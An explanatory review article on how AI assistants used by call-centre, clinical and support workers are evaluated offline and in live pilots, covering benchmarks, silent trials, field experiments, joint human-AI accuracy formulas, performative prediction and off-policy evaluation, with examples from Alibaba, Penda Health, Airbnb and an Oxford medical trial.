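# Offline evaluation and live piloting of AI assistants in human-staffed work

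## AI assistants in staffed work and the ways of testing them

An AI assistant advises a worker, drafts for them, or acts under their supervision, while the worker stays responsible for the case. Call centres, clinics, advice services and software teams use such assistants, and most recent ones run on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An organisation considering an assistant can test it offline, using stored cases, written questions or simulated customers instead of live work. It can also let workers use the assistant on real cases and record what happens. The two approaches can give different results because live outcomes also depend on the worker, the customer and the rest of the day's work.

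*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes customer service in early 2024 at Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. A customer with an order problem first reached a chatbot, which looked up the order history and offered solutions from a fixed list. If that failed, a matching algorithm passed the customer to a human worker, usually someone working from home. Workers had on average 2.68 chats running when a given chat began. Beside the chat window they had the customer's details and a searchable library of standard replies, and some also had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen language models.

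Suppose a customer asks about the status of an exchange. The assistant produces two lines that only the worker can see: a diagnosis (the customer wants the status of an exchange request) and a solution (offer to speed the exchange up). The worker can send a line with one click, copy it into the chat box and edit it, or ignore it and write something else. The customer then agrees or explains that the problem is different. The worker may still have to contact the seller or get approval through a back-office system while other customers wait. When the chat ends, the customer can rate the service from one to five. Alibaba also records whether the customer returns with the same problem within three days, which it treats as a sign that the problem wasn't solved the first time.

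### Three objects of measurement

Three things in this story can go right or wrong separately: the model's answer, the decision the worker and assistant reach together, and the result for the customer and the operation.

The model's answer is the easiest part to isolate, because an expert can compare the diagnosis with the order record without involving a worker or customer. Ni and colleagues used a less laborious check, comparing the problem named in the suggestion with the category the worker recorded at the end of the chat. That check probably overstates the model's accuracy a little, since a worker who has just accepted a diagnosis is likely to file the chat under it.

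The joint decision is the message the worker sends. A correct suggestion does no good if the worker ignores it, and a wrong one only wastes some time if the worker catches it. Alibaba's records distinguish suggestions sent unchanged from those sent after editing, which makes it possible to count adoption, meaning a worker's use of a suggestion in either form. But adoption doesn't show that a suggestion was good. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that light editing can mean that the draft was accurate or that the reviewer barely looked at it. The second possibility is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Someone has to judge the messages themselves to tell the two apart.

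A test can also measure the result, which for Alibaba includes how long the chat took, how the customer rated it, whether the customer returned, and what happened in the worker's other chats. One of these measures can improve without the others, and each has gaps. Customers rated only about 15% of chats. Repeat contact, which followed 38% of chats, can be tracked for every customer, but it misses those who give up. A good decision may also leave the result unchanged, because Alibaba's operating procedures fix what a worker may offer and the assistant did not expand those options.

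Developers often focus on improving an assistant's answers because the results of its use arrive too late to guide development. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at the software company Adobe. The team ultimately cared about user satisfaction and retention, which it could measure only after release. It therefore tracked correctness, assuming that a more correct assistant would eventually improve both. Much of the disagreement between offline and live evidence depends on whether that assumption holds. The team's scoring did account in part for how errors affect users. It ranked answers that look right but are wrong as the most serious errors, followed by obvious failures, and then misunderstandings that users can fix by rephrasing the question.

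### Three roles for the assistant

Alibaba's Qwen assistant makes a suggestion first, and the worker then decides. At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, the software instead checks what the clinician has done. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a clinician fills in a field of the patient record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on, the record system sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician always makes the final decision.

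An earlier version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. The clinicians who most need correcting may never ask for feedback. A tool that reviews every visit avoids this, but its designers have to choose how serious a problem must be before the tool interrupts. If they set the threshold too low, clinicians may start to ignore the alerts.

In another arrangement, the system does the work and the worker supervises. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps or holds a conversation by itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that Alibaba developed in May 2024 and tested that August. The agent handled chats about standardised problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. Each of these chats still had a responsible worker, who could follow it on a dedicated screen while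 serving other customers as usual. Because workers could not watch every chat, Alibaba added algorithms that flag a chat at risk of failing and escalate it, which means passing it to the worker. Workers could also escalate a chat on their own judgement. In both cases, the worker finished the chat without the agent.

Poursoltan and colleagues classify such arrangements by when the human review happens. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews the output and decides whether to use it. With a "human on the loop", the system acts first and staff review afterwards. Alibaba's AI agent falls between the two, because the worker could watch live but did not approve each message. For an assistant that makes suggestions, the joint decision is a message. For a supervised AI agent, it is largely whether and how soon the worker steps in, which a test of the agent alone does not cover.

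### Where the offline/online distinction comes from

The vocabulary comes largely from recommender systems, the software that picks products, films or news for each user. In *Recommender Systems*, Castells and Jannach (2023) trace the field to the early 1990s, when Tapestry filtered email using other readers' opinions and GroupLens predicted a user's ratings of news items from those of like-minded users. A table of past ratings makes a convenient test because researchers can hide some of the entries and see how well an algorithm fills them in. In *Evaluating Recommender Systems*, Shani and Gunawardana describe three kinds of experiment: offline comparisons without users, user studies with a small group of subjects, and large online experiments on real user populations.

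That division is still standard. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a count in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on offline evaluation, which needs no recruits and which other researchers can repeat. They note that its usefulness rests on the assumption that offline outcomes predict performance in real use. *How Researchers Could Obtain Quick and Cheap User Feedback on their Algorithms* (2022) describes offline methods as evaluating an algorithm and online methods as evaluating the whole operating system or the experience it gives its users, a distinction that carries over well to staffed work.

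Web companies made live testing routine through the A/B test, which randomly shows each visitor one of two versions. Live tests are slow and can annoy customers, so companies reserve them for a few candidates. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes this practice as a funnel in which offline estimates remove most candidates and the rest go on to a live experiment. The paper proposes using a language model to stand in for users and pick the better of two lists. This is meant to improve the early filtering while keeping the final live test.

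Medicine developed a similar sequence through drug trials, with small safety studies first, large comparisons later and surveillance after approval. *AI as an intervention* applies the same thinking to clinical software, treating it as something done to patients that should be judged by what happens to them. Staffed work is closer to the clinic than to online shopping, where the person who sees a recommendation is also the buyer. In a call centre or a doctor's surgery, the worker sees the suggestion, but its consequences fall on the customer or patient.

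### The main designs

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method, typically the share the system completes. It can draw on real records, but those records show only what happened after the messages workers actually sent. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such static tests from interactive ones, in which the system must respond to someone. A *simulated user*, a language model instructed to play the customer or patient, makes interactive testing cheap.

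In a *prepared-case experiment*, real workers handle stored or written cases with and without the assistant, and their decisions don't affect any customer. Pathologists call this a reader study. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which three pathologists examined 167 lymph node slides.

A *silent trial*, or shadow mode, runs the system on live cases but hides its output from staff. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service, in which radiologists and other clinicians could not see the software's findings and reviewers examined them afterwards. Hiding the findings prevented automation bias during the test, but it also meant the trial could not measure that bias. Usage of the term varies, and the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*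 notes that health care has no formal guidance on how to run such a trial.

A *live pilot* gives the assistant to a limited number of workers on real cases and records the outcomes. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at the rental company Airbnb with 40 support workers and more than 5,000 cases. For each customer message, the system retrieved relevant policies and past cases and drafted two replies. The worker marked the better one, recorded whether to adopt it and why, and listed any missing knowledge. Workers had time for these steps because the channel allowed hours for a reply, which a live chat would not.

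In a *field experiment*, the organisation works normally but gives the assistant to randomly chosen workers or cases. *Monitoring after launch* means continuing to record errors, escalations, complaints and outcomes once everyone has the assistant.

| Design | Real cases | Real workers | Real consequences | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Stored or written | No | No | The model's answer |
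| Simulated user | No, a model plays the customer | No | No | The model's answers over a whole conversation |
| Prepared-case experiment | Stored or written | Yes | No | The joint decision |
| Silent trial | Yes, as they arrive | At work, but without seeing the output | None from the assistant | The model's answer on current cases |
| Live pilot | Yes | Yes, a limited number | Yes | The joint decision and early signs of the result |
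| Field experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | The result, against a control group |
| Monitoring after launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | The result, usually without a control group |

The rows cannot be simply ranked, because a silent trial uses current cases but has no worker reacting to the output, while a prepared-case experiment includes the worker but not current cases. An assistant can pass both and still fail when a hurried worker meets an unusual customer. Yousef and colleagues therefore hold that a silent trial cannot show whether an assistant reduces workload or changes clinical decisions, and that this requires a later study in which staff see the output.

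### Control groups, chance and uncertainty

A *control group* is a set of workers or cases without the assistant, observed over the same period. Alibaba's experiment with the Qwen assistant ran from 23 January to 19 February 2024, which included the Lunar New Year holiday. The company gave access to 2,895 randomly chosen workers and withheld it from 3,045 others. If it had given everyone the assistant and compared February with December, it could not have separated the effect of the software from that of the season. All the workers had been in the job for less than a year, so the results may not apply to more experienced workers. On 20 February every worker got the assistant, which left no control group, as is usual when a system is monitored after launch.

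Random choice matters because workers who take to a new tool differ from those who avoid it. For that reason analysts first compare everyone who had access with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the assistant. This gives the effect of access. The effect of use follows by division:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ share of cases in which access led to use

If access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 5 seconds, and workers used it in a quarter of their chats, the saving would be 20 seconds (5 ÷ 0.25) per chat in which they used it. This calculation assumes that access changes nothing in the remaining chats. That may not hold where workers handle several customers at once, since time saved on one may go to another. An effect on cases or people that did not use the assistant is called a *spillover*.

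Spillovers also affect the choice of the *unit of randomisation*, which is whatever is randomly assigned to a group, whether a case, a worker, a team or a site. Assigning individual chats yields the most units, but a worker who sees good suggestions in one chat may repeat them in a control chat, which then benefits too. Assigning workers avoids most of this. Assigning whole teams or clinics also limits spillovers between colleagues who copy one another, but leaves far fewer units. Each unit must also stay in the same group throughout the test. Microsoft warns that web experiments often identify visitors by cookies, and that a visitor who clears them may be switched to the other group. Alibaba assigned workers by employee number, which is more stable.

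A *confidence interval* expresses how far chance could have moved a result. Take an invented pilot with 400 chats in each group, in which 38% of control chats and 34% of assisted chats lead to a repeat contact. The difference is 4 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of chats, the usual 95% interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

which here gives 4 ± 6.6 points, or anything from 2.6 points worse to 10.6 points better. With 40,000 chats in each group the same rates would give 3.3 to 4.7 points better. The 95% describes the method: over many repeated experiments, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The formula treats every chat as independent. Chats by the same worker tend to resemble one another, so when chance assigns workers the honest interval is usually wider, and Ni and colleagues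 calculated their uncertainty by worker for this reason.

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when its 95% interval excludes zero. An interval that includes zero does not show that the assistant has no effect. The results of the small pilot above, for example, are compatible with an assistant that prevents a repeat contact in one chat out of ten and with one that causes a few repeat contacts.

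## Why results on fixed data do not determine live results

Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of stored cases, and the workers who will use it are right on 85% without help. The assistant may still not improve their results, because that depends on which of its suggestions they accept.

Let a be the assistant's accuracy, b the worker's accuracy alone, u the share of right suggestions that the worker adopts, and v the share of wrong ones. A worker who rejects a suggestion falls back on their own answer. If the worker and the assistant err independently, so that the worker is no more likely to be wrong where the assistant is wrong, then

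joint accuracy = a[u + (1 − u)b] + (1 − a)(1 − v)b

When the suggestion is right, the worker either adopts it or has a chance b of finding the answer anyway. When it is wrong, the case comes out right only if the worker rejects it and also knows the answer. Subtracting b and rearranging gives

gain over the worker alone = au(1 − b) − (1 − a)vb

This is the share of cases in which a suggestion corrects a mistake, minus the share in which it replaces a right answer. The table shows this difference for hypothetical workers with b = 0.85 and u = 0.6.

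| Assistant's accuracy (a) | Wrong suggestions adopted (v) | Mistakes corrected | Right answers displaced | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in the test | 50% | 8.1% of cases | 4.25% | 88.85% |
| 75%, on harder live cases | 50% | 6.75% | 10.6% | 81.1% |
| 75%, on harder live cases | 10% | 6.75% | 2.1% | 89.6% |

If live cases are harder than stored ones and the assistant's accuracy drops to 75%, the workers do worse than they would alone. The assistant helps them only if its accuracy is above about 82.5%. But workers who adopt only a tenth of the wrong suggestions benefit more from the 75% assistant than less careful workers do from the 90% one.

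When accuracy falls between testing and live use, the cause is often distribution shift, a difference between the test cases and the live ones. *AI as an intervention* cites the example of software for predicting a kidney obstruction in infants. The software performed worse in a silent trial, where the live data differed from the test data in patient age, the proportion of left and right kidneys, and format.

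The break-even point also depends on the worker's skill, and occurs where a/(1 − a) = (v/u) × b/(1 − b). Workers who adopt right and wrong suggestions equally often (u = v) therefore gain only from an assistant more accurate than they are. With u and v as in the first row of the table, a novice who is right 65% of the time gains from any assistant above about 61%, while an expert at 95% needs one above 94%. Skill still affects the results of workers who filter suggestions perfectly. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people who can always tell when the AI is correct and otherwise solve the problem themselves. Because their own skill differs, one reaches 82% and the other 55%.

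An offline test can estimate a, at least for the kind of case it contains. It can also estimate b if someone grades decisions that workers made on the same cases without help. It can't estimate u or v, because nobody in the test sees a suggestion and decides what to do with it. A value of 0.5 for v is plausible. In a laboratory study reported in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judged one cancer image correctly 86% of the time alone and 46% of the time after seeing the AI's wrong answer, which corresponds to a v of about 0.47. Experiments with clinicians have measured more fully how people filter AI suggestions.

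The joint accuracy of 88.85% is also lower than the assistant's own 90%. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered first, saw the AI's answer and then decided. In four of them, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the accuracy of the final decisions was between the two. If people change their minds only where they disagree with the AI, the final decisions can be more accurate than both the clinicians and the AI only when clinicians are right more often than wrong, both when they overrule the AI and when they give way to it.

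### When both make the same mistakes

Some cases are hard for everyone, so human and AI errors are seldom exactly independent. In one of the seven studies, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. According to the counts Campagner and his co-authors report, the endoscopists working alone were right on 86% of the cases the AI got right, but only 52% of those it got wrong.

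The formula can take this into account. Let δ be the share of cases that both get wrong, over and above what independence implies. Each extra shared error leaves one mistake fewer for the assistant to correct, and also one right answer fewer for it to displace. The gain therefore shrinks by (u − v)δ. Careless workers lose little by this, since u and v are close together, but workers who filter well lose a good deal. At the rates at which the endoscopists switched to right and wrong advice, independence would have implied a gain of 5.4 percentage points. Shared errors cut that to 2.7. (The recorded gain was 3.4 points, because the endoscopists also changed some answers with which the AI agreed.)

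*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital measure how often its clinicians and a language model err on the same cases before adopting the model. Clinicians record a diagnosis without help, the model answers from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71%. Two models with 90% accuracy can differ completely in this overlap, since one may fail on exactly the cases that clinicians get wrong while the other gets those cases right.

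The audit needs far more cases than an accuracy test. Amoei and his co-authors suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, and treating the audit as too small if the confidence interval includes that threshold. At the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no published audit of this kind on a hospital's own cases.

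A model that gives answers independent of the clinician's when tested alone may also lose that independence when the two interact. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first. A test that gives the model only the case would miss this effect if the live assistant also reads the clinician's draft.

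A more capable assistant can make the worker and assistant less accurate together. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a worker and an assistant who each have evidence, some of it shared. A worker who treats the assistant's opinion as entirely independent counts the shared evidence twice. Greater capability can then lower joint accuracy when λ > 1 − β/2, where λ is the share of the assistant's evidence that the worker already has and β is the weight the worker gives the assistant (1 is full trust). The drop can be small. By their formula, a fully trusting worker who is right 84% of the time alone, and already has 90% of the assistant's evidence, falls to about 83% with an assistant that is right 70% of the time. Accuracy recovers as the assistant improves further.

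Kong and his co-authors also fitted the model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 points, although people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it should have had. The overlap in evidence was too small to show how much people double-counted it.

### What the formula leaves out

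The formula treats the case as fixed, but workers partly create it. At Penda Health, the model receives only what the clinician has typed so far. A stored record of a finished visit may contain a test result or symptom that the clinician had not yet entered when the live system would have responded. Clinicians may also write shorter notes once they expect the software to fill the gaps, or fuller ones if they find that this improves its advice. The stored cases can also be a biased sample. *AI as an intervention* describes models that look for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, where the true diagnosis is available only for patients whose doctors also ordered an ultrasound scan. A model meant to find patients whom doctors miss would therefore be tested only on patients whom doctors had already chosen to scan.

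Results on fixed data also leave out workers' time. Suppose reading and checking a suggestion takes 10 seconds in every chat, and adopting one saves 30 seconds of typing. Workers who adopt a quarter of the suggestions then lose 2.5 seconds per chat on average (10 − 0.25 × 30), even if every suggestion they adopt is right. They can save time by checking less, but then v rises. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarises research in which over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefit. So v is unlikely to be fixed for a given worker, who may catch an error with one chat open and no queue but send it when busy with three.

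The formula also scores each case separately, so it leaves out spillovers, such as the extra wait for other customers when a suggestion leads to a long chat. Field experiments have measured such effects, but scoring stored chats one at a time cannot capture them because there is no queue.

### Performative prediction

Deployment can also change the later cases on which an organisation judges the system. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants it considers risky. The high rate makes the default that the bank predicted more likely.

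Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the live error of a new model into two parts. Write θ for the new model, φ for the model in use when the organisation collected its data, and D(·) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises under a given model. Risk(θ, D) is the average error of θ on D. Then

live risk of θ = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

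An offline test estimates Risk(θ, D(φ)), the error of the new model on the old cases. The expression in square brackets is the change in error that deployment causes. A larger sample of old cases makes the offline estimate more precise but does not help estimate that change. For example, if an assistant regularly offers to speed up exchanges, customers may learn to ask for it, and next month's chats will no longer resemble the test set. The split is true by definition, so it does not show that the change is large. For a rarely used assistant that only rewords messages, the change may well be negligible.

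Accuracy after launch doesn't show that a model improves outcomes, either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients, so it reserves the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and these patients now die sooner. The survival gap between the two groups widens, so the model appears to distinguish them at least as well as before, and a hospital that monitored only predictive accuracy would count this as a success.

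A different feedback loop arises when workers' decisions become the standard for judging the assistant. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, consider a company that trains each new model on the decisions workers made with the help of the last one. Successive models get better if workers improve on the advice, but if bad advice makes the decisions worse, later models learn from those decisions. The company sees close agreement between model and workers in both cases, so it can't tell which is happening without checking some decisions against the truth.

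In an experiment on how people respond to advice of varying quality, 1,408 participants each worked on ten knapsack problems, in which the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a limit. Participants improved on the advice at many levels of quality. Some submitted solutions worse than the one they were given, although the two were easy to compare, and paying for performance didn't help. The results implied that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. That figure is reassuring, but it comes from one artificial puzzle and is little guide to where a call centre or clinic would settle.

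### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation tries to get closer to live results without a live test. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method takes a log of actions chosen by an old policy, together with their results, and reweights it to resemble what a new policy would have chosen. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the standard inverse-propensity formula:

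estimated value of π = (1/n) × Σ [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

In each logged case i, from 1 to n, the old policy π₀ took action yᵢ in situation xᵢ, and the result was rᵢ. The fraction is the new policy π's probability of taking that action in that situation, divided by π₀'s probability. It gives extra weight to actions that π would take more often than π₀.

In an invented log of 1,000 complaints, the old policy randomly proposed a refund in 80% of cases and an exchange in 20%. Refunds solved 400 of 800 complaints and exchanges solved 140 of 200, for an overall success rate of 54%. A new policy would propose exchanges 90% of the time and refunds 10%. To estimate its success rate from the log, each refund case gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and each exchange case a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The estimate is (400 × 0.125 + 140 × 4.5)/1,000, or 68%. It requires no trial of the new policy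 on customers, but 63 of the 68 percentage points come from the 140 successful exchanges.

Suppose instead that the new policy proposes a refund in 10% of complaints, an exchange in 60% and a voucher in 30%, and that the old policy never proposed vouchers. The same calculation gives 47%, but if vouchers would solve 80% of complaints, the true figure is 71%. The log contains no vouchers, so the formula in effect counts every voucher as a failure. Sachdeva and his co-authors prove the general result that the estimate falls short by the expected reward from the actions missing from the log. A larger log from the old policy doesn't help. An analyst can forbid the missing actions or consider only policies that seldom use them, but both remedies limit the choice of policy. The analyst can also guess the missing actions' results from similar ones, which adds an assumption.

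Gaps of this kind are common because many organisations follow fixed rules. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) points out that a rule that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances leaves no information about the alternatives. Before an assistant's first launch, the logs contain no cases in which a worker saw its suggestions. Off-policy evaluation is therefore much better suited to comparing later versions of an assistant than to predicting the effect of introducing one.

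Free text makes the problem worse, because almost every reply is a new action. A language model's probability for a reply is the product of its probabilities for each successive piece of text, or token. If a new model gives each token in a logged reply a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the weight for a 200-token reply is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows how such weights collapse towards zero, and notes that outside users of a commercial model often can't obtain the probabilities. Its method instead weights human-rated replies from the old model by how close they are in meaning to the new model's replies, and uses the result to correct an automatic judge. In the paper's tests, this method gave smaller errors than the usual ones. But it estimates how people would rate a reply, and a worker may still edit or ignore a reply that raters like.

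Logs from voluntary use can also be biased, because workers may open the assistant mainly for difficult chats, which would make it look worse than it is. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how a small randomised experiment can remove this kind of bias. The experiment measures how people score outputs when models are assigned at random, and replaying stored inputs shows what each candidate model would have written. Together these identify each model's average value, and the large log only reduces the noise in the estimate. Their proof covers single replies that depend only on the stored input, not conversations, where the customer's next message depends on the previous reply.

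The method can still be informative where its conditions roughly hold. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied it to logs from a deployed language-model health coach. A policy of heavy tool use scored best on average, but it harmed users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The system had not recorded the probabilities of its choices, so the analysts reconstructed them, which may have biased the estimates. The finding is best treated as a reason to examine that group before a wider launch.

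### Predicting failure and preventing it

Accurate predictions can also fail to help where no human worker is involved. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic to predict during a task whether an AI agent would fail. On tasks it had not seen, the critic scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every failure above every success. They then had the system intervene when the critic's estimated probability of failure was above 60%. One version undid the agent's last action and let it try again, and the other added a warning to the agent's instructions.

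On 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents, the agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without the critic and at most 38.5% of the time with it. This drop of about 26 percentage points is the study's headline result. On a separate set of only 30 tasks, the same agent's success rate dropped by at least 30 points. Under the best setting, the success rate on the 100 questions did not drop for an agent built on GLM-4.7 and dropped about 2 points for one built on Qwen-3-8B.

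The explanation has the same form as the calculation for workers. If p is the agent's failure rate alone, r the share of failures that intervention repairs and d the share of successes that it spoils, then

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

Intervention helps only if p exceeds d/(r + d). Both r and d depend on the critic's accuracy and on how the agent reacts to an interruption. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, on tasks where it would otherwise have succeeded at once. The Qwen agent's success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% with the critic's interruptions, and 49% with equally frequent random ones. Even intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success by just 4 to 8 percentage points on these questions.

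The same equation identified a setting where intervention helped. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, the Qwen agent failed 89% of the time. Intervention repaired 12% of its failures and spoiled 56% of its successes, so the equation predicted a benefit if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The full test on 202 tasks then showed a gain of 2.8 points. The 56% figure was a rough estimate because so few of the pilot runs succeeded, and Vasudev and colleagues don't expect figures from one kind of task to carry over to another. The size of the losses doesn't transfer to staffed work either, because human workers can ignore a warning more easily than these agents could. The equation still applies there, but using it requires someone to observe what happens after the warning.

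### What offline tests can still settle

Offline tests are still worth running because they cost little, expose no customer to a bad answer and can be repeated for every new version. The paired records that Amoei and his co-authors propose can also put limits on the live effect. In their example, the model could at best correct the 8.0% of cases in which only the clinician was wrong, and at worst spoil the 6.0% in which only the model was wrong. These limits hold if the test cases resemble the live ones and the model changes results only when clinicians adopt its suggestions. They fail if clinicians stop thinking cases through because they expect the model to give an answer. Measuring rare harms also takes large samples. An outcome that occurs in 1% of cases will turn up about ten times in 1,000, which is enough to notice it but not to measure it well.

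A test can justify rejecting an assistant if even perfect filtering would bring too little benefit to cover the assistant's cost, or if the assistant makes errors in a category where the organisation can't tolerate any. Low accuracy alone is a weaker reason. For example, if u is 0.6 and workers are right 85% of the time, an assistant that is right only half the time still helps slightly, provided workers adopt no more than a tenth of its wrong suggestions.

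Ranking versions is the easiest of these uses to defend. In the formula, joint accuracy always rises with a, so the more accurate version produces higher joint accuracy as long as b, u, v and the overlap in errors stay the same. That is plausible for two versions with the same style and layout, but less so when the new version writes more fluently, since its mistakes may be harder to spot. For example, if the assistant's accuracy rises from 90% to 93% but workers now adopt 90% of its wrong suggestions instead of 50%, joint accuracy falls from 88.85% to 88.0%. Comparisons between simulated and real users provide some evidence of how often offline and live scores rank versions in the same order.

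## Benchmarks and simulated users compared with real people

A trial at the University of Oxford found that three language models did far better on medical cases by themselves than people did when using them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in written scenarios. Each participant did up to two of the ten scenarios, choosing one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and naming the medical conditions behind the choice. The trial randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

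The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and the same questions. The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using a model, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

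### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show how far the right answer got in each conversation.

| Model | Alone, names a relevant condition | With a person, a relevant condition comes up | Relevant conditions in the person's answer (average, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
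| None (control group) | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Performance first dropped in the conversation between the person and the model. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with about 95% of cases when the model had the whole scenario. Users often left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently to small differences in wording. When two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

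The second loss was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers named one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people then listed, 38.7% were correct. If all the listed conditions came from the model's suggestions, people adopted correct suggestions only about 1.2 times as often as wrong ones, which would put u barely above v in the joint-accuracy formula.

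The models' ranking also changes from column to column. Command R+ ranked last when tested alone, first in conversation and last again in people's answers, although chance could explain much of the difference in the last two columns.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two common offline tests would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams, from which they selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with the scores of people using them on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts and a short list of answers, so it tests neither of the steps at which the information was lost.

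For the other test, GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. That is well below 94.9%, so the simulation reproduced part of the loss, but the scenarios in which simulated patients failed to name a condition did not predict those in which people failed. Results for the course of action were weakly related. Where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better, people did only 2 to 3 points better. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

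The participants used the models between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. A newer model could reduce the first loss by asking about missing symptoms and might reduce the second by explaining its preferred answer better. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better too. The participants were also laypeople with invented symptoms. Clinicians know which details matter, so both losses could be smaller when they use an assistant.

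### Simulated customers are easier to serve

τ-bench is a widely used test of AI agents in customer service. A language model plays a customer of an invented airline or online shop, and the agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent has to follow the company's policies and make the right changes in a database. Its score depends mainly on whether the final state of the database matches the expected one.

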